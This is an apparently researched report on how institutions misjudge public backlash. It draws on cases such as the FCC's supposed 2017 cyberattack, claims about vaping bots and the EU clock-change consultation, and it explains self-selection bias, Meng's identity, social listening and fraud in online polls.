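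Customers did not return quickly after Cracker Barrel brought back its old logo. Restaurant Dive reports that traffic was down 10% to 11% in November and December, months after the reversal. *Cracker Barrel CEO steps down nearly a year after logo change* (Durbin, 2026) reports that restaurant sales, excluding newly opened or closed locations, fell 7% in the quarter to 30 January 2026 and 2.6% in the quarter to 1 May. They rose 5.8% in the quarter to 30 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cracker Barrel Raises Fiscal 2027 Targets After Sales Gain* (2026). But Cracker Barrel had reported a 4.7% fall in the same quarter of 2025, so sales were only about 1% higher than two years earlier.

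None of this shows how much of the loss the bots caused. They may have pushed the story to people who would otherwise never have heard about the logo, or it may have spread just as far without them. Carter argues, correctly, that once prominent real accounts take up a story, the company has to deal with it whether or not bots helped spread it, but the company can do that without giving in.

The share price adds little evidence. Investors read the same posts as everyone else, so the August fall may have reflected their guesses about customers rather than anything customers had done. The 9% drop in after-hours trading on 17 September is more informative because it followed the company's own traffic figures.

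Cracker Barrel had a better source in its loyalty programme, which had about 9 million members by September. It could have asked a random sample of them a few questions on the weekend of the YouGov poll. Members are probably fonder of the chain than other customers, but the company knew they were real people and could have checked how often they ate there.

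## When a genuine reaction is dismissed as fake

The FCC's 2017 net neutrality consultation drew millions of fake comments. During it, the agency also mistook a crowd of real people for an attack, and it stood by that mistake for 15 months.

### The FCC's cyberattack

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver asked viewers of his HBO programme, *Last Week Tonight*, to file comments supporting net neutrality. The FCC's comment website slowed badly that night and the next day. The agency blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors" and said it had suffered distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send a site so many requests that ordinary visitors can't get through.

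Some officials suspected that Oliver's viewers had caused the trouble. David Bray, then the FCC's chief information officer, disagreed. In an email quoted by Federal Times, he wrote that he was "99.9% confident" that outsiders were deliberately tying up the server. He argued that Oliver had attracted internet trolls, and that normal people can't file comments over and over in less than a millisecond.

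The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, looked for the evidence behind this claim and published its findings in August 2018. The table draws on Federal Times and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*.

| Evidence the investigators sought | What they found |
|---|---|
| The analysis that the press release referred to | It didn't exist, and nobody had done one since |
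| Server logs and supporting documents | Not readily available |
| The paperwork that FCC procedures require after a security incident | None |
| A report to the Department of Homeland Security | None |
| The FBI's agreement that this was not a "significant cyber incident", which the FCC had described to Congress | Two FBI employees said the bureau had agreed to no such thing |
| Signs of the coordination a DDoS attack involves | Too few to support the claim |

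Bray had relied on the observations that many requests to the site had not led to a comment and that the supposed bots were coming from cloud computing providers. But a crowd of real people could produce both patterns. People who keep reloading a page that won't open make many requests without filing anything, and a campaign website that forwards its supporters' comments may well run on cloud servers.

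The timing suggested that the visitors were real, since traffic rose when the programme aired and when people shared links to the comment page on social media. A security contractor told the investigators that most of the traffic came from this sudden popularity and from flaws in the system's design. The inspector general found a little unusual activity and could not entirely rule out individual attacks, but judged this activity far too small to have slowed the site.

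The false account lasted partly because outsiders had nothing to check. When Gizmodo reported in 2017 that the FCC had no written analysis of the attack, a spokesman called reports of missing documentation "categorically false". The agency also did not answer some congressional demands for information, according to Fortune (2018). Its chairman, Ajit Pai, replied to two senators in June 2017 but repeated the false account.

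Communication inside the agency was also poor. *Last Week Tonight* had emailed the FCC's press staff before the broadcast, but nobody told the IT department. Tony Summerlin, an adviser to that department, told the investigators that he had argued with Bray over the wording of the press release. But Pai wrote that Summerlin and another official had assured him that bots had caused the incident, according to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. If both men are right, Summerlin never told the chairman about his doubts.

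Pai (2018) said that the inspector general had asked his office not to discuss the investigation. That request may explain the agency's several months of silence, but not its earlier refusal to reconsider.

Senator Ron Wyden called the story "convenient cover" for ignoring the public. The inspector general called it "at best" a "rush to judgment" and referred the matter to prosecutors over possible false statements to Congress, but they declined to bring charges. A friend of Bray's said the investigators had never contacted Bray, so his side of the story is missing. The evidence proves carelessness, but not that anyone invented the attack to silence critics.

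### The liar's dividend

People sometimes deliberately call real evidence fake. In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit they gain by doing this. These false claims become more plausible as the public learns more about fabrication.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by calling a true story false. They ran five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real news story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement from the politician calling the story false. One version of the statement said nobody can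 tell what is true any more, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Among people who read the story as text, the politician's claim that nobody can know the truth raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the claim that the story was a smear raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists count 0.2 as a medium effect.) In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

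Video was much harder to deny. Two experiments tested both kinds of statement, and only one of the four tests found a gain. Claiming a smear produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the experiment run just after the 2022 elections.

Calling the story fake also worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations. But it beat a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying the story, which politicians did long before deepfakes.

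The evidence that people believed the lie is less clear. In the last experiment, which asked about belief most directly, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw a denial. Three earlier experiments with vaguer questions found no clear effect on belief. The design may exaggerate the dividend, because participants saw the denial almost immediately after the story. But the politicians were out of office, and an active one with loyal supporters might gain more.

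A newer experiment found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they called the clip a deepfake, and about 3.0 when they apologised.

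The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schiff and colleagues compared a denial of video evidence with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared a denial with an admission of being drunk at work. Some of the gap in the second study probably comes from the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues attribute only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference to people's greater suspicion that the clip was manipulated. They collected the data in early 2024, so the experiment can't show how people respond now that convincing fake video is much easier to make.

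None of these experiments tested an institution that calls its critics fake. Unlike a politician who dismisses a recording as fake, a company that calls its customers bots is contradicting people who know the claim is false and can say so. The claim may also make them angrier. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check removed the politician's gain, although the gain in that experiment was already small. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of bot accusations on Twitter, called for research into what happens to public debate when people dismiss human opinions as "bot chatter".

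### Vapers and bots

In September 2019, during an outbreak of severe lung injuries among people who vaped, the Trump administration said it would ban most flavoured e-cigarettes. Vapers objected on Twitter. The following month the Public Good Projects, a public health charity, published an analysis of tweets about e-cigarettes and tobacco. It attributed nearly 80% of them to probable bots "posing as passionate pro-vaping individuals", according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*.

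The charity's definition of a bot explains much of that figure. Joe Smyser, who defended the report, told BuzzFeed News that "what we were really looking for is automation". The charity checked for about 100 signs of it, such as automatically retweeting a hashtag or never posting anything original. A real person who set an account to retweet a slogan could count as a bot, or what Smyser called a "cyborg". The definition is reasonable for measuring how messages spread, but it doesn't support the phrase "posing as".

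The sociologist Amelia Howard quotes the report's breakdown as 22.6% human, 20.8% suspected bots and 56.6% confirmed bots. The headline figure could have been 57% or 77%, depending on whether the charity counted the suspected bots. These percentages are shares of tweets, not accounts.

A reporter had sent Howard a draft that gave five "bot" accounts as examples. She searched for the quoted tweets and identified all five accounts in less than half an hour. Three belonged to vaping advocates she knew of, one to a British online retailer, and one to Vaping360, the website that published her article. Howard, a vaping advocate herself, had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone could have repeated her search. The charity cut the examples from the published report because, Smyser said, readers could identify the accounts. Five accounts are too few to give an error rate for more than a million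 tweets, but they suggest that the charity had not checked its best examples by hand.

Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher who had studied vaping bots, thought the figures sounded plausible but said nobody could take them at face value without a detailed method.

Vapers and their supporters often cite a different analysis as proof that the opposition was human, but its abstract describes no test for automation. *#FlavorsSaveLives* (2021) sorted 2,500 tweets containing the phrase "Flavors Save Lives" by theme. It found that 76.5% were about voting against politicians, while 11.0% insisted that the author was not a bot, which a bot could also tweet. *Vaping Advocates are Being Called Bots!* (Cross, 2022), an article on a vape retailer's website, quotes an unnamed study, probably this one, as concluding that the backlash was "not coming from automated accounts but instead real-life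 people who can vote".

The two analyses hardly overlap. The Public Good Projects collected every kind of tweet about e-cigarettes or tobacco, including advertising, from February to the start of June 2019. *#FlavorsSaveLives* followed a protest slogan from May 2019 to May 2020, and use of the slogan peaked in November 2019. Automated shops could have posted most of the first set and real voters most of the second. The charity also stopped collecting tweets three months before the federal announcement, so its data can't show who objected to the announcement.

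A third analysis did cover the right weeks. In WIRED's *There's a suspicious pro-vaping campaign targeting Donald Trump on Twitter*, the detection firm Astroscreen said it had found a coordinated, inauthentic campaign. In 15 days, 5,873 accounts had used the protest hashtags 52,166 times, an average of about nine uses per account, or less than one a day. Almost 1,000 of the accounts were new that month, but older accounts produced 78% of the uses. The campaign started the day after the government's announcement, which is also when a genuine protest would start. The new accounts may be fake or may belong to people who joined Twitter because they were upset.

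Some of the accused tried to prove they were real. WFTV showed vapers posting videos and photographs of themselves, including a man with a sign reading "3 Years Smoke Free". That was fairly good evidence in 2019. An AI model can now make a picture like that in seconds, so real people have lost an easy way to answer the accusation. Vapers also protested outside a Trump rally in Dallas, which is harder to fake, though a protest can't show how many others agreed.

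Vaping supporters have also made this accusation. In 2018 a pro-vaping website dismissed about 500,000 anti-vaping comments to the Food and Drug Administration as spam. The agency confirmed that some comments were auto-generated, but did not suggest that every anti-vaping commenter was fake. It added that its decisions rest on evidence and that commenting "is not a vote".

### When people adopt a complaint that bots spread

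When people dispute whether a public reaction is genuine, both sides are often partly right. Bots may repeat a complaint that people have already made, or people may first see a complaint in a bot's post and then decide that they agree. In either case, the people's objection is genuine.

Suppose 500 bots post that a bank's new fee will apply to pensioners, and 2,000 customers then call to complain. If it does, the customers are right and the bank should answer them. If pensioners are exempt, the anger is real but based on a mistake, and the bank should correct it. Telling the callers that bots misled them would help only in the second case, and even then explaining the exemption would help more.

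It is difficult to prove that people took the complaint from the bots. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes X removing a batch of inauthentic accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the profits of data-centre companies. Many Americans had the same worries, but they didn't necessarily get them from those accounts. Evidence that they did would include a distinctive phrase or false detail that began with the fake accounts and later appeared in real people's posts. If people were complaining before the bots arrived, or complained just as much after the platform removed them, the bots probably had little effect.

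### What to show before calling a reaction fake

The evidence an institution needs depends on what it plans to say.

| Public statement | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Automated accounts took part" | Logs or account histories that rule out ordinary use, checked by hand | A high bot score, a new account or a sudden surge |
| "Most of the messages were fake" | An estimated share that stays above half after allowing for the detector's errors | The share of messages that software flagged |
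| "The public does not really object" | Direct evidence from the people concerned, such as a survey of randomly chosen customers | Any number of proven bots |
| "Our opponents organised this" | Payments, contracts, account records or testimony | A shared slogan, or a motive |

Before an institution says a reaction is fake, it should finish a written analysis and keep the records behind it. The FCC would not have met this standard on the first day. Someone with no stake in the disputed decision should then review the analysis and be free to tell the institution's head if it is wrong.

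The reviewer should first look for ordinary explanations, such as a broadcast, a campaign email, a news story or a fault in the institution's own system. One call to the FCC's press staff would have turned up the email from Oliver's programme. The reviewer should also try to find real people among the suspected fakes, by contacting a random sample of them or reading their full account histories. This can be quick, as Howard's search took only half an hour.

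An institution that publicly calls a reaction fake should publish the same details as an agency that has screened a consultation: the rule it used to identify suspected fakes, the rule's error rates, and the results with and without those suspected fakes. If security or privacy prevents it from releasing the logs, it can let an independent auditor examine them.

An institution that can't yet meet this standard can answer the press by saying, "We have seen signs of automated activity and are investigating. We are also reading the complaints." If it has made an accusation that turns out to be wrong, it should correct the accusation as publicly as it made it and reconsider any decision that relied on it. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017, almost eight months before its inspector general reported that the supposed attackers had been members of the public.

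## Why a large response can misstate public opinion

Even when every message is authentic, the people who respond may be unrepresentative. A larger response does little to fix this, as the European Union found when it consulted the public on seasonal clock changes.

### The clock-change consultation

Clocks across the EU go forward an hour in March and back an hour in October. In the summer of 2018, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, asked the public whether to end the practice. It received about 4.7 million replies in six weeks, more than in any of its earlier consultations. According to the Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements* (2018), 84% of respondents wanted to end the clock changes.

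Nobody has shown that fake replies played any part in this. The Commission removed repeat replies from the same email address, which left 4,552,330. It also searched the questionnaires for organised campaigns and found none.

Germany has about 16% of the EU's population but supplied 70% of the replies. Almost 4% of Germans took part, while in all but three countries the figure was below 1%. The Commission noticed the imbalance during the consultation and paid for advertisements in 26 other countries. Replies from those countries rose by around 30%. However, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending and management, found that replies remained unevenly spread across countries until the end.

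Commission staff wrote that the consultation was neither a representative survey nor a citizens' vote. But the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said, "The people want this, we will do this," according to The Independent's *EU set to stop countries turning clocks back and forwards*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which would have ended the clock changes, is dated 12 September, less than four weeks after the consultation closed. The auditors criticised the Commission for not telling respondents that their answers would be an important basis for a law. The questionnaire also did not highlight what would happen if neighbouring countries chose different times.

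National governments, which must approve EU laws together with the European Parliament, did care about that. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) reported that they wanted a proper impact assessment before agreeing to anything. Parliament backed the proposal in March 2019 by 410 votes to 192, according to EconoTimes' *EU Clock Changes Continue as Council Has Yet to Agree* (2026), but talks between the governments stalled that year.

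More than eight years after the consultation, Europeans still change their clocks. In 2025 Poland suggested a two-year trial of permanent summer time, and the other governments asked for more analysis. The Commission started a study in February 2026 and expects to finish it by the end of the year, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ongoing study on discontinuing seasonal time changes* (2026). nra.lv's *Zināms, kad Eiropā beidzot notiks balsojums par pulksteņa grozīšanas atcelšanu* (2026) reports that Lithuania hopes for a vote in June 2027.

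The consultation did little to help the governments break the deadlock, though it may not have caused the deadlock itself. Respondents agreed on abolishing the clock change but disagreed about what should replace it, with 56% preferring permanent summer time and 36% permanent winter time.

### What surveys found

Surveys that did not rely on people volunteering their views on clock changes found much less enthusiasm for abolishing them. Spain's public polling institute, CIS, surveyed 4,090 adults by telephone for its *Barómetro de noviembre 2023* (2023). YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2023) covers six EU countries and Britain. The Irish Times' *State downplays results of its own poll* reports the result of an Amárach Research poll of 1,000 people, commissioned by Ireland's justice department. The Irish consultation figure comes from *Irish overwhelmingly reject clock change*, by the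 local radio station KFM.

| Country | Consultation replies for abolition | Survey | For ending the change | For keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 93% | CIS, 2023 | 66% | 23% |
| Spain | 93% | YouGov, 2023 | 42% | 46% |
| Ireland | 88% | Amárach, 2019 | 66% | 34% at most |
| Italy | more than half | YouGov, 2023 | 32% | 56% |

Some of the gap may come from timing and question wording rather than from who answered. Most of these surveys came five years after the consultation. YouGov described daylight saving time as moving the clocks forward in summer so that evenings stay light for longer, then asked whether to continue it. A Spaniard who hates changing the clocks but loves long evenings could reasonably have said yes. CIS asked about ending the twice-yearly change, which is closer to the Commission's question. Of the Spaniards it surveyed who were neither indifferent nor undecided,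 75% wanted to end the change, still 18 points below the consultation figure.

The large German share explains only part of the problem with the consultation's result, though it gets most of the blame. In every country except Greece and Cyprus, most of the citizens who replied wanted abolition, so there would still have been a large majority if each country had been given its proper weight. The larger distortion was probably within countries. More than 90% of respondents rated the importance of getting their way at 7 or more out of 10. About 10% of the Spaniards in the CIS survey volunteered that they didn't care either way, and people like that rarely fill in a consultation form.

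The consultation may still have correctly indicated which side was larger. Weighted by population, YouGov's results for the six EU countries come to roughly 53% for stopping and 36% for continuing. That is far below 84% support for stopping, and in Italy and Spain more people favored continuing. The 84% figure has nevertheless been repeated as a fact about the public. Parapolitika, a Greek news site, describes abolition as having the support of "84% of European citizens".

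Ireland's justice department ran a poll and an open online survey, and the results suggested different views on sharing a time zone with Northern Ireland. In the poll, 82% opposed any change that would put Ireland and Northern Ireland in different time zones, according to the Department of Justice and Equality's *Ireland to oppose ending of seasonal clock changes*. In the online survey, which drew more than 16,000 responses, only 21% said that having the same time as Northern Ireland was important to their answer, and 67% said it made no difference.

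The minister cited the poll and left out the online survey. A spokesman explained that the online respondents had selected themselves and might care more about clocks than about the border. The minister was right to prefer the poll, although the two questions were not identical. But the department's press release also left out the poll's finding that 66% favoured abolition, which was less convenient for the government. An institution that reports only the convenient results of a good survey can mislead people as badly as if it had relied on a poor survey.

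### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for exactly how far a self-selected group's average can be from the population's.

Let R be 1 for each person in the population who responded and 0 for everyone else. Let Y be 1 for each person who favours abolition and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share of the population that responded. The average of R × Y over the whole population is the share of people who both responded and favour abolition. Dividing that average by f gives support among respondents, which is the result the institution sees.

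The covariance of R and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of R × Y minus f times true support. Dividing the covariance by f therefore gives the error:

support among respondents − true support = covariance of R and Y ÷ f

A covariance equals the correlation between the two quantities times both their standard deviations. For a quantity that is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, the standard deviation is √(f × (1 − f)). Substituting this in gives Meng's identity:

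error = correlation between responding and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calls the three parts the data defect correlation, the data deficiency and the inherent difficulty of the problem. The first is zero if people with different opinions are equally likely to respond. The second shrinks as more of the population responds, and reaches zero when everyone does. The third is largest when opinion is evenly split, because people then disagree the most.

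The formula is exact, but an institution rarely knows the correlation. To calculate it, the institution would need to know the population's true opinion, which is what it is trying to find out.

### How much 4.6 million answers are worth

The EU had about 512 million people in 2018, so f was about 0.9% and √((1 − f) ÷ f) was about 10.5. If opinion was evenly split, its standard deviation was 0.5. With a correlation of 0.005, chosen purely for illustration, the error would then be 0.005 × 10.5 × 0.5, or about 2.6 percentage points.

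A random sample of only about 360 people would have a typical error that small. This number is the *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would be as accurate, on average, as the answers the institution has. For a large population it is approximately f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ correlation², which here is 0.0091 ÷ 0.000025, or about 360.

A small difference in people's willingness to respond is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. In this example, 0.95% of those who favour abolition replied, compared with 0.85% of those who oppose it. The table shows the effect of other assumed correlations, given the same turnout and an evenly divided public.

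| Assumed correlation | Supporters who reply | Opponents who reply | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91% | 0.89% | 0.5 points | about 9,100 |
| 0.005 | 0.95% | 0.85% | 2.6 points | about 360 |
| 0.02 | 1.09% | 0.71% | 10.5 points | about 23 |
| 0.05 | 1.37% | 0.43% | 26 points | about 4 |

The real consultation may have been nearer the bottom of the table. Suppose true support was 60%, close to the YouGov result for the six EU countries excluding "don't knows". The consultation would then have been wrong by 24 points, which requires a correlation of about 0.047 and gives an effective sample size of about four people. Supporters would have been 3.5 times as likely to reply as opponents, which is easy to believe if supporters are annoyed twice a year and opponents are fairly content.

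Treating the 4.6 million as a random sample would have given a margin of error of about 0.05 points, but even the correlation of 0.005 produces an error more than 50 times that size. Meng called this the "Big Data Paradox" and summed it up as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" (quoted in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, 2026).

Twice as many replies with the same correlation would have reduced the error only from 2.6 points to 1.8. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) explains that the size of the population matters too. A random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for the EU as for a single city. But if people choose whether to reply and the correlation stays the same, 1,000 replies are much less accurate for the EU because they make up a far smaller share of its population.

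An institution that has run a consultation and a good survey on the same question can treat the survey result as the truth and calculate the correlation. This gives it only a rough guide to how far to trust its next consultation, because a different topic may attract different people.

The identity also leaves some errors out. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the researchers behind a very large health survey, points out that it covers only the bias from who ends up in the sample. It doesn't cover the effect of question wording, which may account for most of the difference between the two Spanish surveys.

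### A few people write most of the posts

The clock consultation counted each email address once, but on social media one person can post 50 times. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, measured how unevenly people post by linking survey answers to the Twitter accounts of 2,791 American adults. Its report *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The typical member of that group tweeted 138 times a month, while the typical user tweeted twice. In a 2021 Pew study, the most active 25% of users produced 97% of the tweets.

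Twitter users were younger, better educated and more likely to be Democrats than American adults overall. The heaviest users were also more likely than other users to say they tweeted about politics. These findings predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. The mix of users has since changed, so they may no longer lean Democratic, though a small group probably still writes most of the posts.

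Suppose that 10% of a company's followers write 80% of the posts about it, and that 60% of these frequent posters dislike a new product, compared with 30% of the other followers. If people post in line with their opinions, 54% of posts will be hostile (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%), although only 33% of followers dislike the product. Counting each account once corrects for the frequent posters, but it still leaves out the opinions of followers who never post.

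Readers tend to misjudge how many people are behind the posts they see. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans. On average, respondents thought that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was about 3%, and that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the true figure was 8.5%. This is probably because a few very active users produce most of this material, and readers infer the number of people from the number of posts.

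Readers also overestimate how angry each poster is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked people who had just posted a political tweet how outraged they felt, then showed the tweets to others. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported.

Neither study tested managers or officials during a backlash, and a toxic comment is not the same as an objection to a policy. But a chief executive who scrolls through replies could still make both mistakes, particularly on a platform that shows the most provocative posts first. Staff can reduce the risk by reporting how many separate accounts posted and giving executives a random sample of posts instead of the most popular ones.

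### Social listening compared with polls

*Social listening* means measuring opinion by collecting and classifying public posts. Its results have sometimes matched those of polls closely. *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), by O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, compared the mood of tweets with surveys of American consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009 and found correlations as high as 0.8. But *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, by Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, extended the comparison to later years and found that the two no longer matched. A company that had dropped its surveys because of the early result could not have noticed the change, because it would have had no survey results to compare with the tweets.

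*Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Pew, 2013) compared reactions on Twitter with polls for eight political events in 2012 and early 2013. After a federal court ruled against California's ban on same-sex marriage, 46% of the Twitter conversation was positive about the ruling and 8% was negative. In a poll of people who had heard about the ruling, 33% were happy with it and 44% were disappointed or angry. But Twitter was more conservative than the polls on some of the other events, so Pew could not have corrected the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

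A poll also records an answer from everyone who takes part, including people who had not thought about the subject until the interviewer called, while posts come only from people who thought it worth mentioning.

### Whether weighting closes the gap

Analysts often try to correct an unrepresentative sample by *weighting* it, which means counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex. This can work well. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015) describes how Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled Xbox users, 93% of whom were men, before the 2012 US presidential election. Their adjusted estimates came close to those of leading poll analysts.

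They could do this because participants had shared a lot about themselves, including their party and how they voted in 2008. A person's last vote is an excellent predictor of their next one. Social media posts seldom include this kind of information, and software that guesses a user's age or sex from a profile adds its own errors.

Weighting fails if people with the same recorded characteristics hold different opinions, and those opinions affect whether they respond. Two Spanish women of the same age, education and city may feel differently about changing the clocks, and the one who objects more strongly is more likely to fill in the form.

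In 2021 a survey that recruited Americans through Facebook was collecting about 250,000 responses a week, weighted by age and sex. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared its estimates with official vaccination records. By May the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A large Census Bureau survey that also weighted by education and race was 14 points too high. At one stage, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

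The survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* that they had designed it to spot changes quickly and in small areas, not to give the most accurate national percentage. They estimated that its effective sample size for deciding which areas needed resources was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This is a good defence, because a survey that is 17 points too high everywhere and every week will still show correctly which county is behind and whether the rate is rising.

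The same defence applies to social listening as long as the bias stays roughly constant. A company that normally sees 40 complaints a day and suddenly sees 400 knows that something happened, even if it doesn't know what share of customers is unhappy. But during a controversy, the bias often changes. A famous person's post can bring in thousands of people who have never mentioned the company before, so the share of hostile posts may jump without any customer having changed their mind.

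### What social listening does well

The greatest advantage of social listening is speed. Posts about a faulty product or a misunderstood announcement can appear within minutes, before a polling firm could write a survey. They can also raise problems that nobody at the institution thought to ask about. A bank surveying customers about its new app might ask about design and fees and never learn that blind customers can't log in. One post from a blind customer would be enough to reveal the problem, because the bank can test the login page itself.

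Chicago's health department used tweets to find unsafe restaurants. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris et al., 2014) describes software that searched for local tweets mentioning food poisoning. Between March 2013 and January 2014, staff identified 2,241 such tweets, of which 270 contained a specific complaint. Staff replied with a link to a reporting form. Reports submitted through the form led to inspections of 133 restaurants, 21 of which failed.

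People who tweet about food poisoning are not a representative sample of diners, so the 16% figure doesn't estimate the share of Chicago restaurants that were unsafe. The department only needed to know which kitchens to visit, and its inspectors could check each complaint when they got there.

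## Polling when AI can answer the survey

An institution that wants to know how many people object to a decision has to ask people it has chosen, including those who would never post about the decision. Following up complaints, as Chicago's inspectors did, isn't enough. Many polls now run online, where AI agents (programs that can operate websites by themselves) can fill in a questionnaire. Anyone who commissions a poll during a controversy therefore needs to know how the pollster found the respondents and whether they are people.

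### Designing the poll

A rail company might announce the closure of its ticket offices and receive thousands of hostile posts. Before it writes any poll questions, it has to decide whose opinion it needs. If it fears losing revenue, it should poll its customers, including those who have recently stopped travelling, rather than all adults, many of whom haven't taken a train in years. If it wants to know whom the closures would hurt, it should ask people who can't use ticket machines. A town council might want to hear from residents, and a minister from voters, whether or not they take the train.

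The company should then write down which result would change its plans. Suppose it decides to keep the offices if more than 15% of passengers object. Managers who favour the closures would then find it harder to dismiss 18% as too few. With a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error around 15% is about 2.2 percentage points, so a result between roughly 13% and 17% would be too close to call. The company should also decide beforehand what it would do in that case.

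"Do you support or oppose closing the ticket offices, or do you have no opinion?" is a better question than "How worried are you about losing your ticket office?", which assumes that people are worried. The survey software should also randomise the order of the answers, because inattentive people tend to pick one near the top. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew survey from November 2024 that asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the United States legally. The share saying no was 43% when that answer came first and 34% when it came second. Random ordering keeps this habit from favouring one side. A large gap between the two versions is also a sign that many respondents aren't reading the questions.

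### Choosing the sample

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some polling organisations keep a panel of people they recruited this way. Pew, for example, picks US home addresses at random and writes to them. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of survey takers who volunteered, usually for payment. An institution can also draw a random sample from its own customer list.

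| | Probability panel | Opt-in panel | Customer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually days, if the panel already exists | Hours or days | Hours or days, if the contact details are current |
| Cost | Highest | Low per answer | Low, apart from staff time |
| Main errors | Some people decline to join or answer | Volunteers differ from the population, and some answer falsely | The list leaves people out, and many ignore the invitation |
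| Exposure to fakes | Low | High, but varies widely by panel | Low if invitations go only to accounts with a purchase history |

Opt-in panels attract fraud because one person can open many accounts. Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* gives a hypothetical example in which someone makes $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. Members of Pew's own panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive an average of $11 per survey, so a cheat could make about $22 a month. This argument applies only to people who want money. Someone who wants to change a result would still need Pew's invitation letters to reach addresses they can use.

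Pew accepts that opt-in polls can match probability polls on what all adults think about a topic, and adds that badly weighted probability polls have missed recent election results. Opt-in polls are least accurate on young adults and on anything rare. YouGov's one-weekend poll about the Cracker Barrel logo is therefore fairly reliable in finding that 76% preferred the old design. But only 6% of respondents, about 60 people, ate there regularly, and a few dozen careless answers could have changed what that group appeared to think.

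The rail company's best start is probably its customer list. It can send each sampled passenger a link that works once, and compare their answers with their actual journeys. But the list will leave out people who pay cash at the ticket office, who are the passengers most likely to object. Interviewers could reach them at randomly selected stations and times.

### Bogus answers before AI agents

Opt-in polls were getting false answers well before AI could take surveys. In 2020, Pew compared six sources of online respondents and found that 4% to 7% of people in the opt-in samples answered untruthfully or illogically, as Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reported. Pew later asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. According to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 12% of those under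 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

Most of these people wanted to finish quickly and collect a reward rather than influence anything, and saying yes often helps people qualify for more surveys. Some probably claimed to be young or Hispanic for the same reason, since researchers look hard for both groups. False answers are therefore concentrated among respondents recorded as young or Hispanic. In December 2023, The Economist and YouGov published an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans called the Holocaust a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong.

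A British case lasted longer. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published a report based on YouGov polling which claimed that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12%, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The charity retracted the report in March 2026, after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its data. A survey that used random sampling had found no revival in churchgoing. Pew Research Center notes that the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

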